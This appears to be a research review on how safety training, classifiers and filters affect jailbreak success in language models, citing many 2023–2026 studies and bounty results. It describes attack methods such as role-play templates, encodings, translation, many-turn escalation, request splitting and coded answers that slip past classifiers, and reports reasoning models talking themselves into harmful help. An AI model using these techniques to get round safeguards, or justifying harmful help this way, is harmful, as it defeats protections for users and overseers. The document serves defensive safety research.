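With the original data, the judge's precision was 61% and its true positive rate was 97%, so the judged rate of 49% corrects to about 31%. With the new data, precision was 76% and the true positive rate was 89%, so the judged rate of 25% corrects to about 21%. The correction shrinks the fall from 24 points to roughly 10, though the labelled samples are too small to give a precise figure.

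### Safety training that made models less safe

Changing the safety data can also backfire. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attempt to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model. The researchers sent o1-mini about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three smaller student models on its answers. They tested the models on a separate set of 3,150 prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. On that test, o1-mini itself had an ASR of 3.1%.

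| Student | ASR before | Average ASR after | Range over runs | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 12.4% (four runs) | 11.7% to 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 19.7% (five runs) | 18.8% to 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.6% (five runs) | 8.2% to 8.9% | 4.0% |

Gemma became much easier to jailbreak and Qwen slightly easier. Results varied little between runs, so the training seed does not explain either rise. The paper also describes Llama as less safe, based on the run that reached 13.9%, but that change was not statistically significant in the paper's own test (p ≈ 0.73), and the other three runs ended slightly below the starting rate. (The paper gives the four-run average as 12.73%, but the listed results average 12.37%.) The share of Llama's answers that the judge called safe did fall, from 77.3% to 73.4% on average, mostly because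 more answers were incoherent or irrelevant.

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes. The students may have amplified o1-mini's occasional failures. They may also have forgotten some of their earlier training, which would fit their lower scores on a mathematics test. Finally, many of o1-mini's answers were careful discussions of a sensitive subject rather than plain refusals. The researchers call these "boundary" refusals. A student that imitates them may learn to engage with the subject without learning where to stop. A classifier labeled 33.1% of the training answers as boundary refusals and 57.2% as simple refusals.

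The last column of the table supports the third explanation. After training only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start, and Gemma's rise shrank by about half. But this version also left out the remaining 9.7% of answers, which include any where o1-mini complied with the request, so some of the improvement may come from removing plainly bad examples. The change also cut the amount of training by more than two-fifths.

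The experiment used no harm limit, written rules or restriction on drift, so it does not show that a constraint backfired. But several constraint-based methods also train on another model's safe answers, and they could have the same problem if nobody filters those answers. Results in other studies also vary. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 4B on an older model's answers, jailbreak success fell sharply on both.

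### Larger models

Small size does not seem to explain why Gemma 2 2B, the smallest student, worsened the most. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training on larger models, the attack success rate also rose, from 4.8% to 11.6% on Gemma 3 12B, from 3.2% to 11.6% on Llama 2 13B, and from 6.9% to 7.7% on Qwen3 14B.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI studied the effect of size more directly in 2024. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* describes tests on Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but share their training data. The models were used to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and not spam, rather than to chat, and the attacker added ten tokens to cause errors. Without any defence, larger models were somewhat harder to fool on average. But a different random seed or a slightly earlier checkpoint could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more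 than increasing it tenfold.

Larger model size improved robustness more clearly after adversarial training. In each round, the researchers attacked the model and added some of the attacked texts, correctly labelled, to its training data. Larger models learned from fewer examples and ended up harder to fool. In one test on film reviews, the final attack ran for three times as many steps as the attack used in training. After ten rounds of training, it succeeded less than 20% of the time on the larger models and about 50% of the time on the smaller ones. Training against random tokens also gave larger models, but not smaller ones, some protection against an attack that searches for a suffix.

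The full paper, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), added Qwen2.5 models and a test with harmful requests from StrongREJECT. It again found that without safety training, larger models are not reliably more robust. When attacker and defender both double their computing power, attacks succeed more often, though this advantage shrinks as models grow. Larger models need fewer attacked examples in training, but each example takes so much more computing power that they gain less from the same amount of it. Neither study tested a harm limit or written rules, but both suggest that a drop in jailbreak success on a small model may underestimate the drop that the same safety data would produce in a larger one.

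Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, looked at general ability instead of size. They had language models attack 29 target models in more than 600 pairings, on 50 HarmBench requests with up to 25 tries each. For each target, they compared the highest attack success rate any attacker reached with the target's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test. The success rate declined slowly as targets approached the strongest attacker's score and rapidly once they passed it.

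A newer model can resist an old attacker better simply because it is more capable, so a developer who credits new safety training could be wrong. More capable models may also have had more safety training, and the study by Panfilov and colleagues cannot separate the two effects. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than expected from their test scores, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety tuning. Later Llama models lost this advantage, so a developer's next model may not be as resistant as its earlier ones.

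Small models may also struggle with methods that rely on self-criticism. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang attributed Llama 3-8B's repetitive answers to its small size and suggested having a stronger model clean up its revisions before training. The experiment did not test that explanation because it included no larger model. Chacón Menke and Phan compared four models of similar size and found that they differed widely in self-criticism. All four did fairly well on a separate test of recognising harm.

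### Later training on harmless tasks

Later fine-tuning can undo safety training even when the new data are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models extra refusal training with either 256 or 10,000 safety examples. They then fine-tuned every version on 100 ordinary instructions. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful requests from HEx-PHI, averaged over two seeds.

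| Starting point | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Qwen2.5 7B before | Qwen2.5 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 72.4% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 67.5% |

The extra safety training removed every measured failure, but most of the benefit disappeared after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. In three of the four comparisons, the model with extra safety training ended up worse than the released model did. The fine-tuning was fairly aggressive, and Llama lost 14 to 16 points on MMLU, so part of the collapse in its refusals may reflect general damage to the model. Qwen's refusals also collapsed, although it lost only 3 to 5 points.

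Training with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, did less harm. Across the six versions, the attack success rate ranged from 0.1% to 24.5% after 100 examples and from 9.1% to 58.8% after 5,000, so LoRA slowed the loss of protection but didn't prevent it.

The fine-tuned models retained the ability to refuse. Guo and colleagues inserted the internal state from the final layer of the safety-trained Llama into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying at the first token of the answer. Starting answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% on the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples. Retraining on ten safety examples brought ASR back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

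Training in mathematics and programming can have a similar effect. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared reasoning models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi-4 families with the chat models they came from. On StrongREJECT's plain harmful requests, ASRs were below 5% for the chat models and 60% to 95% for the reasoning models. The difference held for models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

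The reasoning models still labelled 95% to 99% of harmful requests unsafe when asked. But they often generated reasoning that justified helping. When asked for help with a theft, for example, a model might assume that the user was a security professional, although the user had not said so. Such reasoning appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful cases, so it explains only part of the loss.

To prevent the loss, Yong and Bach mixed 50 examples from STAR-1, the set of policy-based reasoning described earlier, into 1,000 science and mathematics examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. About 37% of its safe answers still contained an excuse for helping, but the model did not go on to help.

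Most of these tests used plain requests, so they don't show that resistance to jailbreaks comes back along with the refusals. Chang and colleagues provide one measurement with jailbreak prompts. As measured with WildGuard, the released OLMo 2 1B model failed to refuse 24.8% of them after supervised fine-tuning, 38.7% after preference training and 42.8% after reinforcement learning that added no safety data. The share of harmless requests it answered also rose, from 55.7% to 70.0%, so part of the change was a general shift towards answering. Developers who measure a fall in jailbreak success after safety training should repeat the test on the final model they release.

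### Falls on more than one model family

Several methods have lowered jailbreak success in more than one family of models, but only some of the experiments isolate the constraint.

| Training | Model families | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | Eight, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen | Very low ASR, but no clear advantage | DPO on the same preferences |
| Decoupled refusal training | Llama and Mistral | Falls of 62 and 65 points | Ordinary refusals |
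| Policy reasoning (STAR-1) | Llama and Qwen | Falls on every model | The same models before training |
| Consistency training (BCT and ACT) | Gemma and Gemini | Falls on all five models | The same models before training |
| NSPO | Llama and Qwen | Falls on both, mainly on plain requests | The same models before training |
| E-DPO | Mistral | Falls of 5 and 8 points | DPO on the same preferences |
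| Recovery examples | Llama | Falls of 18 to 83 points | The same model before training |

Decoupled refusal training has the best evidence of improving on ordinary safety training in more than one model family. SafeDPO was tested most widely, but its result is evidence against the constraint. Google develops both Gemma and Gemini, so they may have more in common than two unrelated families would.

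*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) trained two reasoning models, R1-7B and R1-8B, on about 1,000 examples. The method worked on both, regardless of which language model had written the harm assessments in the data. The number of harmless examples mattered more. With fewer than 100, the models refused far too much, and with 500, they gave noticeably more harmful answers. The right number may differ for other models, so a developer applying the method to one would have to test it again with both jailbreaks and harmless requests.

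## Whether the effect holds across types of attack

Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3, a model from April 2023, to refuse harmful role-play. Wei and colleagues tested it on 32 harmful requests. The role-play template that had worked best on GPT-4, where it succeeded 75% of the time, never worked on Claude. But encoded requests succeeded 38% of the time, and an attack that combined several techniques succeeded 81% of the time. Claude also refused a harmless question inside a role-play template, so it had probably learned to reject the template whether or not the request was harmful.

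### Two reasons for failure, and what they predict

Wei and colleagues give two reasons why jailbreaks succeed. The first, competing objectives, is that a prompt can make a model's training to refuse conflict with the rest of its training. When the researchers altered two simple attacks of this kind to remove the conflict, the number of requests that succeeded on GPT-4 fell from 7 to 2 for one and from 8 to 0 for the other.

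If this explanation is right, more refusal examples won't fully remove the weakness, because the training objectives themselves conflict. Role-play and other hand-written templates should still work in some form, and so should searches for suffixes that make a model likely to begin by agreeing. Many-turn conversations probably will too, since a model that has helped for ten messages has to contradict its earlier answers to refuse the eleventh. Wei and colleagues suggest that a full solution might mean teaching values from pretraining onwards, which is close to what the midtraining experiments attempt.

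The second reason, mismatched generalization, is a gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers, and it can widen as models improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't read encoded requests and gave harmful help on only 3% of them, while the more capable GPT-4 helped with 34%. If this explanation is right, translation, encoding and unusual writing styles will work until the safety data cover them, and each new ability will open another gap.

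Neither reason applies to repeated sampling, which relies on any small chance of a harmful answer that remains after training. The evidence for both reasons is also indirect, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models.

### How the predictions have fared

Tests of released models in 2026 fit the prediction about unusual styles. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests in five styles, including theological and bureaucratic prose, and sent them to 31 models. Plain requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and rewritten ones 37% to 65%, depending on the style. Anthropic's models had the lowest success rate on rewritten requests, at 17%, which was still 14 points higher than their rate on plain ones. The rewritten prompts also gave the model an analysis task, so they exploit competing objectives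 as well as unusual style, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Experiments that control the training data give less support to Wei and colleagues. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. After training on plain harmful requests alone, the defended model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding hand-written jailbreaks and suffix-search attacks to the training data raised this only to 96.6%. If safety training protected a model only on the kinds of input it contained, the version trained on plain requests should have done much worse. However, the defence could have a high average and still be weak against one family of attacks, and the starting model's earlier safety training may have included some of these well-known attacks.

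Yong and Bach trained Qwen and Llama models on safety reasoning examples that contained only plain harmful requests, yet three simple attacks succeeded much less often on both after training. The protection was weaker on WildJailbreak, a collection with nearly 5,000 different tactics, and training on a larger set of the same kind of examples did not help. Yong and Bach conclude that the training data need to include jailbreaks. But in STAR-1's own tests, success rates were low on 250 WildJailbreak prompts, so how much weaker the protection is may depend on the model or the judge.

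In at least one case, training against some attacks made others more effective. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies prompts containing harmful text that breaks off partway, which models tend to continue. After safety tuning on three categories of these prompts, the model became more vulnerable to most of the other categories. It also improved more on complete prompts than on the incomplete ones it had been trained on. The paper's explanation is that refusing abruptly conflicts with the model's tendency to continue a text coherently, which is an instance of competing objectives.

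How far a result generalizes depends on what the researchers kept out of the training data. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* used 100 HarmBench requests for training and 100 others for testing, all disguised in the same format. This tests protection against new requests but not against new disguises. *DARWIN* (2026) instead left whole attack families out of training. It trained a separate filter, called a guard, rather than the chat model itself, but variety in the training attacks mattered. As the pool grew from 50 to 200 attack strategies, the success rate of the excluded families fell from 54% to 26%, compared with 49% when the pool was fixed at 50.

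### Adapters trained without any jailbreaks

Lowet and Kurzeja first trained add-on modules on examples of refused requests and successful jailbreaks, and found that the modules protected poorly against unseen jailbreaks. They then switched to training on about 18,000 pieces of advice and stories based on Anthropic's constitution. An operator applies the resulting "constitutional adapters" when the model runs, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The researchers did not compare the adapters with training the whole model on the same documents.

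One variant uses the constitution module alone. The other subtracts the control module, trained on the handbook without values:

adjusted weights = original weights + α × (constitution update − control update)

α sets the strength and is normally 1. Both modules absorb the style of the synthetic documents, and the subtraction is meant to leave only what the constitution added. When Lowet and Kurzeja subtracted only the control module, the model's defences also got weaker. This is evidence that the control module had not simply learned to comply, since subtracting it would then have added refusals.

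They tested the adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. These are the attack success rates (ASRs), averaged over three training seeds:

| Attack | No adapter | Constitution | Constitution minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 35% | 5% | 13% |
| Disguise as a coding task | 25% | 2% | 1% |
| Rewriting inside a harmless-looking task | 24% | 2% | 1% |
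| Hand-written templates | 56% | 3% | 1% |
| Repeated sampling, 75 tries | 76% | 26% | 13% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model, 15 tries | 44% | 19% | 3% |
| Many-turn conversation, gradual escalation | 99% | 89% | 75% |
| Many-turn conversation, planned around the goal | 95% | 77% | 59% |

Gains against many-turn attacks averaged about 15 points with the constitution module alone and about 30 with the control subtracted. These are the largest gains of any defence in the study, but the attacks' success rates started so close to 100% that most attacks still worked. The gains also varied with the training seed. Against gradual escalation, the subtracted variant gained 16 points with one seed and 34 with another.

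The low rates in the first four rows are evidence against a strict reading of mismatched generalization, since a coding disguise looks nothing like a story about an AI behaving well. The number of tries doesn't fully explain the high rates in the last two rows. The rewriting attack made a similar number of calls to the model and could also revise its prompts after each reply, but it succeeded only 3% of the time against the better variant, so something about the conversation itself seems to weaken the protection.

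A safety instruction in the system prompt, without any training, lowered the success of each of the first four attacks by 20 to 24 points, about as much as the adapters did on three of them. On the two many-turn attacks, it lowered success by only 3 and 5 points. A study that used only fixed, single-message attacks would not have shown this difference.

The adapters raised over-refusal by 10 to 18 points and lowered scores on coding and tool use. The effects were generally similar in three other model families, but somewhat smaller and less consistent.

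### From single requests to conversations

Much safety training uses single exchanges, while an attacker can spread a request over many. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, work out when protection should carry over. Without further assumptions, training on single exchanges guarantees nothing. Two models can have the same training loss even if one of them gives a harmful answer on every turn of a conversation and the other never does. Under certain conditions, however,

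expected number of harmful answers ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

B is the sum of the original model's probabilities of producing harmful tokens over the conversation, and ρ is the share of B that arises at points with a counterpart in the training data. Δ measures how strongly training suppressed harm on those counterparts, and ε measures how much a model's behaviour can differ between a point in the conversation and its counterpart. L is any risk that training added elsewhere.

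Suppose ρ is 0.8, Δ is 3 and L is zero. If ε is 0.5, the bound is 31% of B. If ε is 1.5, the bound is the whole of B, and the training guarantees no reduction at all. Mismatched generalization corresponds to a small ρ or a large ε, and an attacker who finds an unfamiliar kind of conversation can produce either. (B also refers to the conversations that the attack produces with the trained model. A low bound therefore doesn't prove that the trained model is safer than the original would be in its own conversations.)

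*TRACE* trains models at the level of individual tokens. It compares the starting model with a copy that has lost its ability to refuse, and gives more weight to the tokens of a safe answer where the two models diverge. In harmful answers, it lowers the probability of selected tokens and their likely replacements. Li and colleagues trained five open models on single requests and tested them with seven multi-turn attacks. The average attack success rate was 29.0%, compared with 52.8% for previous methods, and the new method had the lowest rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. So training on single requests can partly protect a model in conversations. Scores on two general tests fell by at most 1.2 points.

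### Other languages

Translation is a natural test of mismatched generalization because it changes the language of a request but not its meaning, and safety data probably contain far more English than Swahili. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 6% of 200 plain HarmBench requests in English and 54% in Bengali, a gap in the direction the theory predicts.

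Disguising requests in formal logic reversed the order, with attacks succeeding 74% of the time in English and 30.5% in Bengali. Atil and colleagues suggest that models decode complicated disguises better in their stronger languages. An attack fails if the model can't decode it, so a low success rate in Bengali may be due more to the model's weak Bengali than to good safety training.

Protection against a particular attack can also depend on the language. Another attack in the study never succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4 in English, but it worked on 44% of requests in Turkish and 47.5% in Swahili. Testing only in English would have missed this weakness. Atil and colleagues also tested two defences, a self-checking instruction and a separate classifier. Their effects varied by language too, but neither defence changes the chat model's weights.

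Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate a model's general safety from the difficulty of a prompt and the effect of a language. They collected 1.9 million answers from 61 configurations of closed models, each a model with particular sampling settings, in ten languages. They then fitted a response model of the kind that psychologists use for exams:

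P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the added difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. For a model with θ = 2 and a prompt with β = 0.5 and α = 1, the probability of a safe answer in English is 82%. It drops to 55% in a language where γ = 0.3, τ = 1 and δ = 0.

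Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, which have relatively little text to train on. These were all 16 of Grok's configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Grok's configurations gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts explains little of this difference, since it occurred in only 2.2% of Grok's responses, according to a check. GPT models, by contrast, were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

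On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations were again weaker in English, though fewer of them came from Grok and more from GPT. Several configurations can share one model, so the 22 come from far fewer models. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few serious mistranslations produced some of its most extreme values.

Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal, and they can't tell whether Grok's weakness in English comes from its training because the companies do not publish their safety data. They cite earlier work by Shen and colleagues that gives more direct evidence that the effect of training depends on the language. In that work, alignment training often brought larger improvements in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones.

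Translating a many-turn attack into another language doesn't reliably make it stronger. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), many-turn attacks drew harmful responses 53% to 84% of the time in English, depending on the model. Rates in Afrikaans were mostly close to these. Some other languages had lower rates but also more gibberish and unrelated answers, so poor translation may explain the lower rates.

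### Known attacks and attackers who adapt

Attackers can use prompts outside the test set. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences with very low attack success rates on fixed attacks mostly failed against adaptive ones.

The success rate on a fixed set of attacks is a lower bound on what a determined attacker can achieve. If the strongest of ten attacks succeeds on 5% of requests, the best possible attack succeeds on at least 5% and may succeed on nearly all of them. The same is true of the model before training, so a reported fall from 40% to 5% compares two lower bounds. The gap between the success rates of the best possible attacks on the two models could be larger, smaller or zero. The fall is evidence about known attacks and doesn't limit how often other attacks could succeed.

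Even an attacker who only chooses among known attacks can succeed much more often than any single attack does, and an average over attack families doesn't show this. In Wei and colleagues' tests of GPT-4 and Claude, none of the 28 attacks worked on all 32 requests, but for each request at least one of them worked on each model.

Researchers also do not agree on which known attacks to use. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and found no broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently to leading models. Equal drops in jailbreak success in two studies may therefore reflect protection against quite different attackers.

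A developer can reply that a bound is too much to ask, and that making attacks harder is still worthwhile. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and say they did not study how hard each defence is to break. Many people who try a jailbreak probably copy one they found online, and training that blocks it will stop those who can't devise another. An attack that needs hundreds of tries also gives the operator more chances to notice it. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest raising an adapter's strength during suspicious-looking sessions, which would limit over-refusal for everyone else. Tests of released models have begun to measure directly how much effort it takes to break them.

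The effort needed to find an attack matters more when every request needs its own search than when one disguise works for almost any request and others can copy it. Developers can retrain once an attack becomes known, but they may have to keep doing so. In *DARWIN*, attacks from a pool of 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against a guard trained when the pool held only 50. Later guards resisted the earlier attacks better, but new attacks still got through.

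## What tests of released systems show

A test of a released system such as Claude or ChatGPT measures the combined protection from the model's safety training and the safeguards around it. A filter may block a jailbreak before the model reads it, another may cut off the answer, and the company may investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Leaderboard* that companies hosting their own models can add layers like these to safety training, and usually do. Customers and regulators need to know the combined protection, which an experiment on the model alone can't measure. But a test of the whole system doesn't show how much of the protection comes from training, let alone from one constraint within the training.

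### The attribution problem

For a jailbreak to work on a filtered product, the model has to comply and the filters have to miss it:

product ASR = (share of attacks the model would comply with) × (share of those that the filters miss)

An attack success rate (ASR) of 4% could come from a model that complies with 80% of attacks, behind filters that miss 5% of those, or from a model that complies with 8%, behind filters that miss half. Filters also make improvements from training look smaller. If new training cut the first model's compliance from 80% to 40%, and the filters still missed 5%, the product's ASR would fall by only 2 points, from 4% to 2%. Both rates would halve, but the ASR would fall by less than half if the filters missed a larger share of the remaining attacks. They might, because the attacks that training stops may be the crude ones that filters catch anyway.

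The layers around a model can greatly affect how often it refuses requests. *RefusalBench*, a May 2026 comparison of 19 leading models on the same biology research prompts, found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Using a model through Anthropic's programming interface multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 21, which would raise a 10% refusal rate to 70%. (The 95% interval runs from about 6 to 78 when the analysis allows for the clustering of answers by model.) Almost all of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8%, carried the same reason code, and *RefusalBench* attributes the effect to how users access the model rather than to the model's weights. It would therefore probably be a mistake to credit those refusals to Anthropic's training.

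In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared Kimi K3 with and without its provider's filter. The filtered version ran on the developer's own service with reasoning turned on, while the unfiltered version ran on another company's service with reasoning turned off. A difference in jailbreak success between the two could therefore come from the filter, the reasoning or the hosting.

### Claude with and without its filters

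Developers can switch off their own filters and keep everything else the same, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their classifiers are filters trained on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway.

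Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. With its safety training but no classifiers, the model gave harmful help on 86% of them. With the classifiers, the rate was 4.4%, so the classifiers missed only about 5% of the attacks that the model would have complied with.

The 86% is easy to misread as the share of jailbreaks that work on Claude. The researchers built the prompts to be effective:

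1. They started with ten questions about chemical weapons.
2. They disguised the questions by combining published jailbreak techniques, weaknesses they had found in-house, and changes to the text such as ciphers and translation.
3. They tried the prompts on a "helpful-only" model, one without training to be harmless, and discarded those that did not produce a harmful answer.

The set therefore left out attacks too clumsy to work even on a model with no safety training. It included some attacks designed to get past classifiers, and it covered only one subject. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least a quarter of the topics in the helpful-only model's answers, including at least two harmful ones. Because of these choices, the 86% is a poor guide to how often an ordinary attempt succeeds. They don't make the comparison between the filtered and unfiltered versions unfair, although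 the researchers used their jailbreak data to choose the classifiers' thresholds, which may have made the 4.4% slightly too low.

The experiment varied only the filters, but the choice of prompts also allows a rough estimate of the effect of safety training. Every prompt had worked on a helpful-only model, so the attack success rate without safety training was close to 100%, and safety training stopped about one attack in seven.

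A separate test had a similar result. In an earlier programme, people had tried to break a prototype of the filtered system. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the prompts from that programme on several versions of the model. The ASR was about 16% for the helpful-only version and about 14% after harmlessness training. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The fall from 16% to 14% is about 12% in relative terms, but both figures are approximate, and rounding alone could put it anywhere between 6% and 18%.

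These results understate how much safety training reduces jailbreak success. The people who wrote these prompts were attacking a model that already had the training, and they had little reason to keep sending prompts that it refused. They adapted their attacks to that model, and the same prompts were then used unchanged on the helpful-only one. The synthetic prompts have a similar bias, since published jailbreaks are mostly ones that have beaten some safety-trained model. The researchers think the helpful-only version's 16% was low because attackers had altered the meaning of their questions to get past the filters, so that answers no longer addressed the original harmful request.

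Both results support the narrower claim that once an attacker has found prompts that beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety training, the training does little more to stop them, but filters can still block most of them. Anthropic has used Constitutional AI on Claude, but the comparison covers all of Claude's harmlessness training and does not isolate the effect of its written principles.

In preliminary experiments, the researchers had also fine-tuned the chat model on successful attacks, but the protection did not reliably carry over from one setting to another, for example from ordinary text to code. They cite this as one reason for turning to classifiers.

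### People against the classifiers

Anthropic also paid people to try to break the system with a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a subject. In the first programme, about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions without finding one. But the prototype they tested refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which would make almost any system harder to break. The improved version, which had the 4.4% result, raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to computing costs.

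In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude guarded by the new classifiers for a week, and 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts. The system held for five days, and then four people got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier to break than a real product would be, because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and nobody updated the classifiers during the week.

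In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then looked for weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking text, or have the model write its answer in a code that made sense only alongside the question. To counter these attacks, the researchers used an "exchange" classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Later versions reduced computation by screening all traffic with a lightweight check and passing only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final version, the lightweight check is a probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from the chat model's internal states.

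Paid attackers tested each version. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would.

| Filter system | Model it protected | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
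| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate, and nobody in its test found a universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours. According to Anthropic, it adds roughly 1% to computing costs. But its rate is very uncertain because it is based on one vulnerability. If the final system had been no better than the first one in the table, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The attempts also weren't independent, since each person made many.

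The chat model changed along with the filters, so some of the difference in robustness may come from the model rather than the filters. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the model change matters little, because earlier results showed that the classifiers largely determine how robust the system is. That is reasonable for the large gaps between filtered and unfiltered models, but less convincing for small differences between filtered ones. The bounty rules and questions also changed between versions. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

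The probe makes future comparisons even harder. It uses the model's internal states, so new safety training could change how well it works. It may therefore no longer be possible, even in principle, to separate the effects of training from those of filtering.

Attacks that get past filters can also make the model less capable. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A successful attack can therefore still produce advice that is often wrong.

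### What a reliable jailbreak costs

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared four leading products by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of known attacks, such as personas, fictional documents and encodings. They made 1,000 attacks by combining the blocks at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500 by hand. All 1,500 were fixed in advance. The 360 harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these domains.

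| Product | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

About one random attack in 16 was universal against Grok, and about one in 56 against Gemini. The $14,000 cost given for the two products that held is a statistical lower bound, not the price of a jailbreak that somebody found. The tests found no universal attack against them in 1,000 attempts, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. FAR.AI adds in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find with its own tools, and that a product that held is not certified secure. The tests left out attacks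 that adapt to the target's replies, which tend to work better against strong defences.

The test conditions were nearly identical. The two products that resisted the jailbreak attempts started at a medium reasoning setting, and the other two started at high. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference can't explain the ranking.

If anything, the counts for Grok and Gemini may be too low. In a check against human labels, the automatic judge missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures. With those error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed 33%, so even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average and might not count as universal. (The misses may be concentrated in half-hearted answers, in which case strong attacks would lose less.)

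A gap between $58 and more than $14,000 is large enough to matter to anyone choosing or regulating a product. It is much less useful for judging training methods, because the four models could have had equally good safety training and still produced this ranking. FAR.AI counts refusal training, filters and monitors of the model's reasoning as safeguards, and it credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. Its recommendations to developers also concentrate on filters and monitoring.

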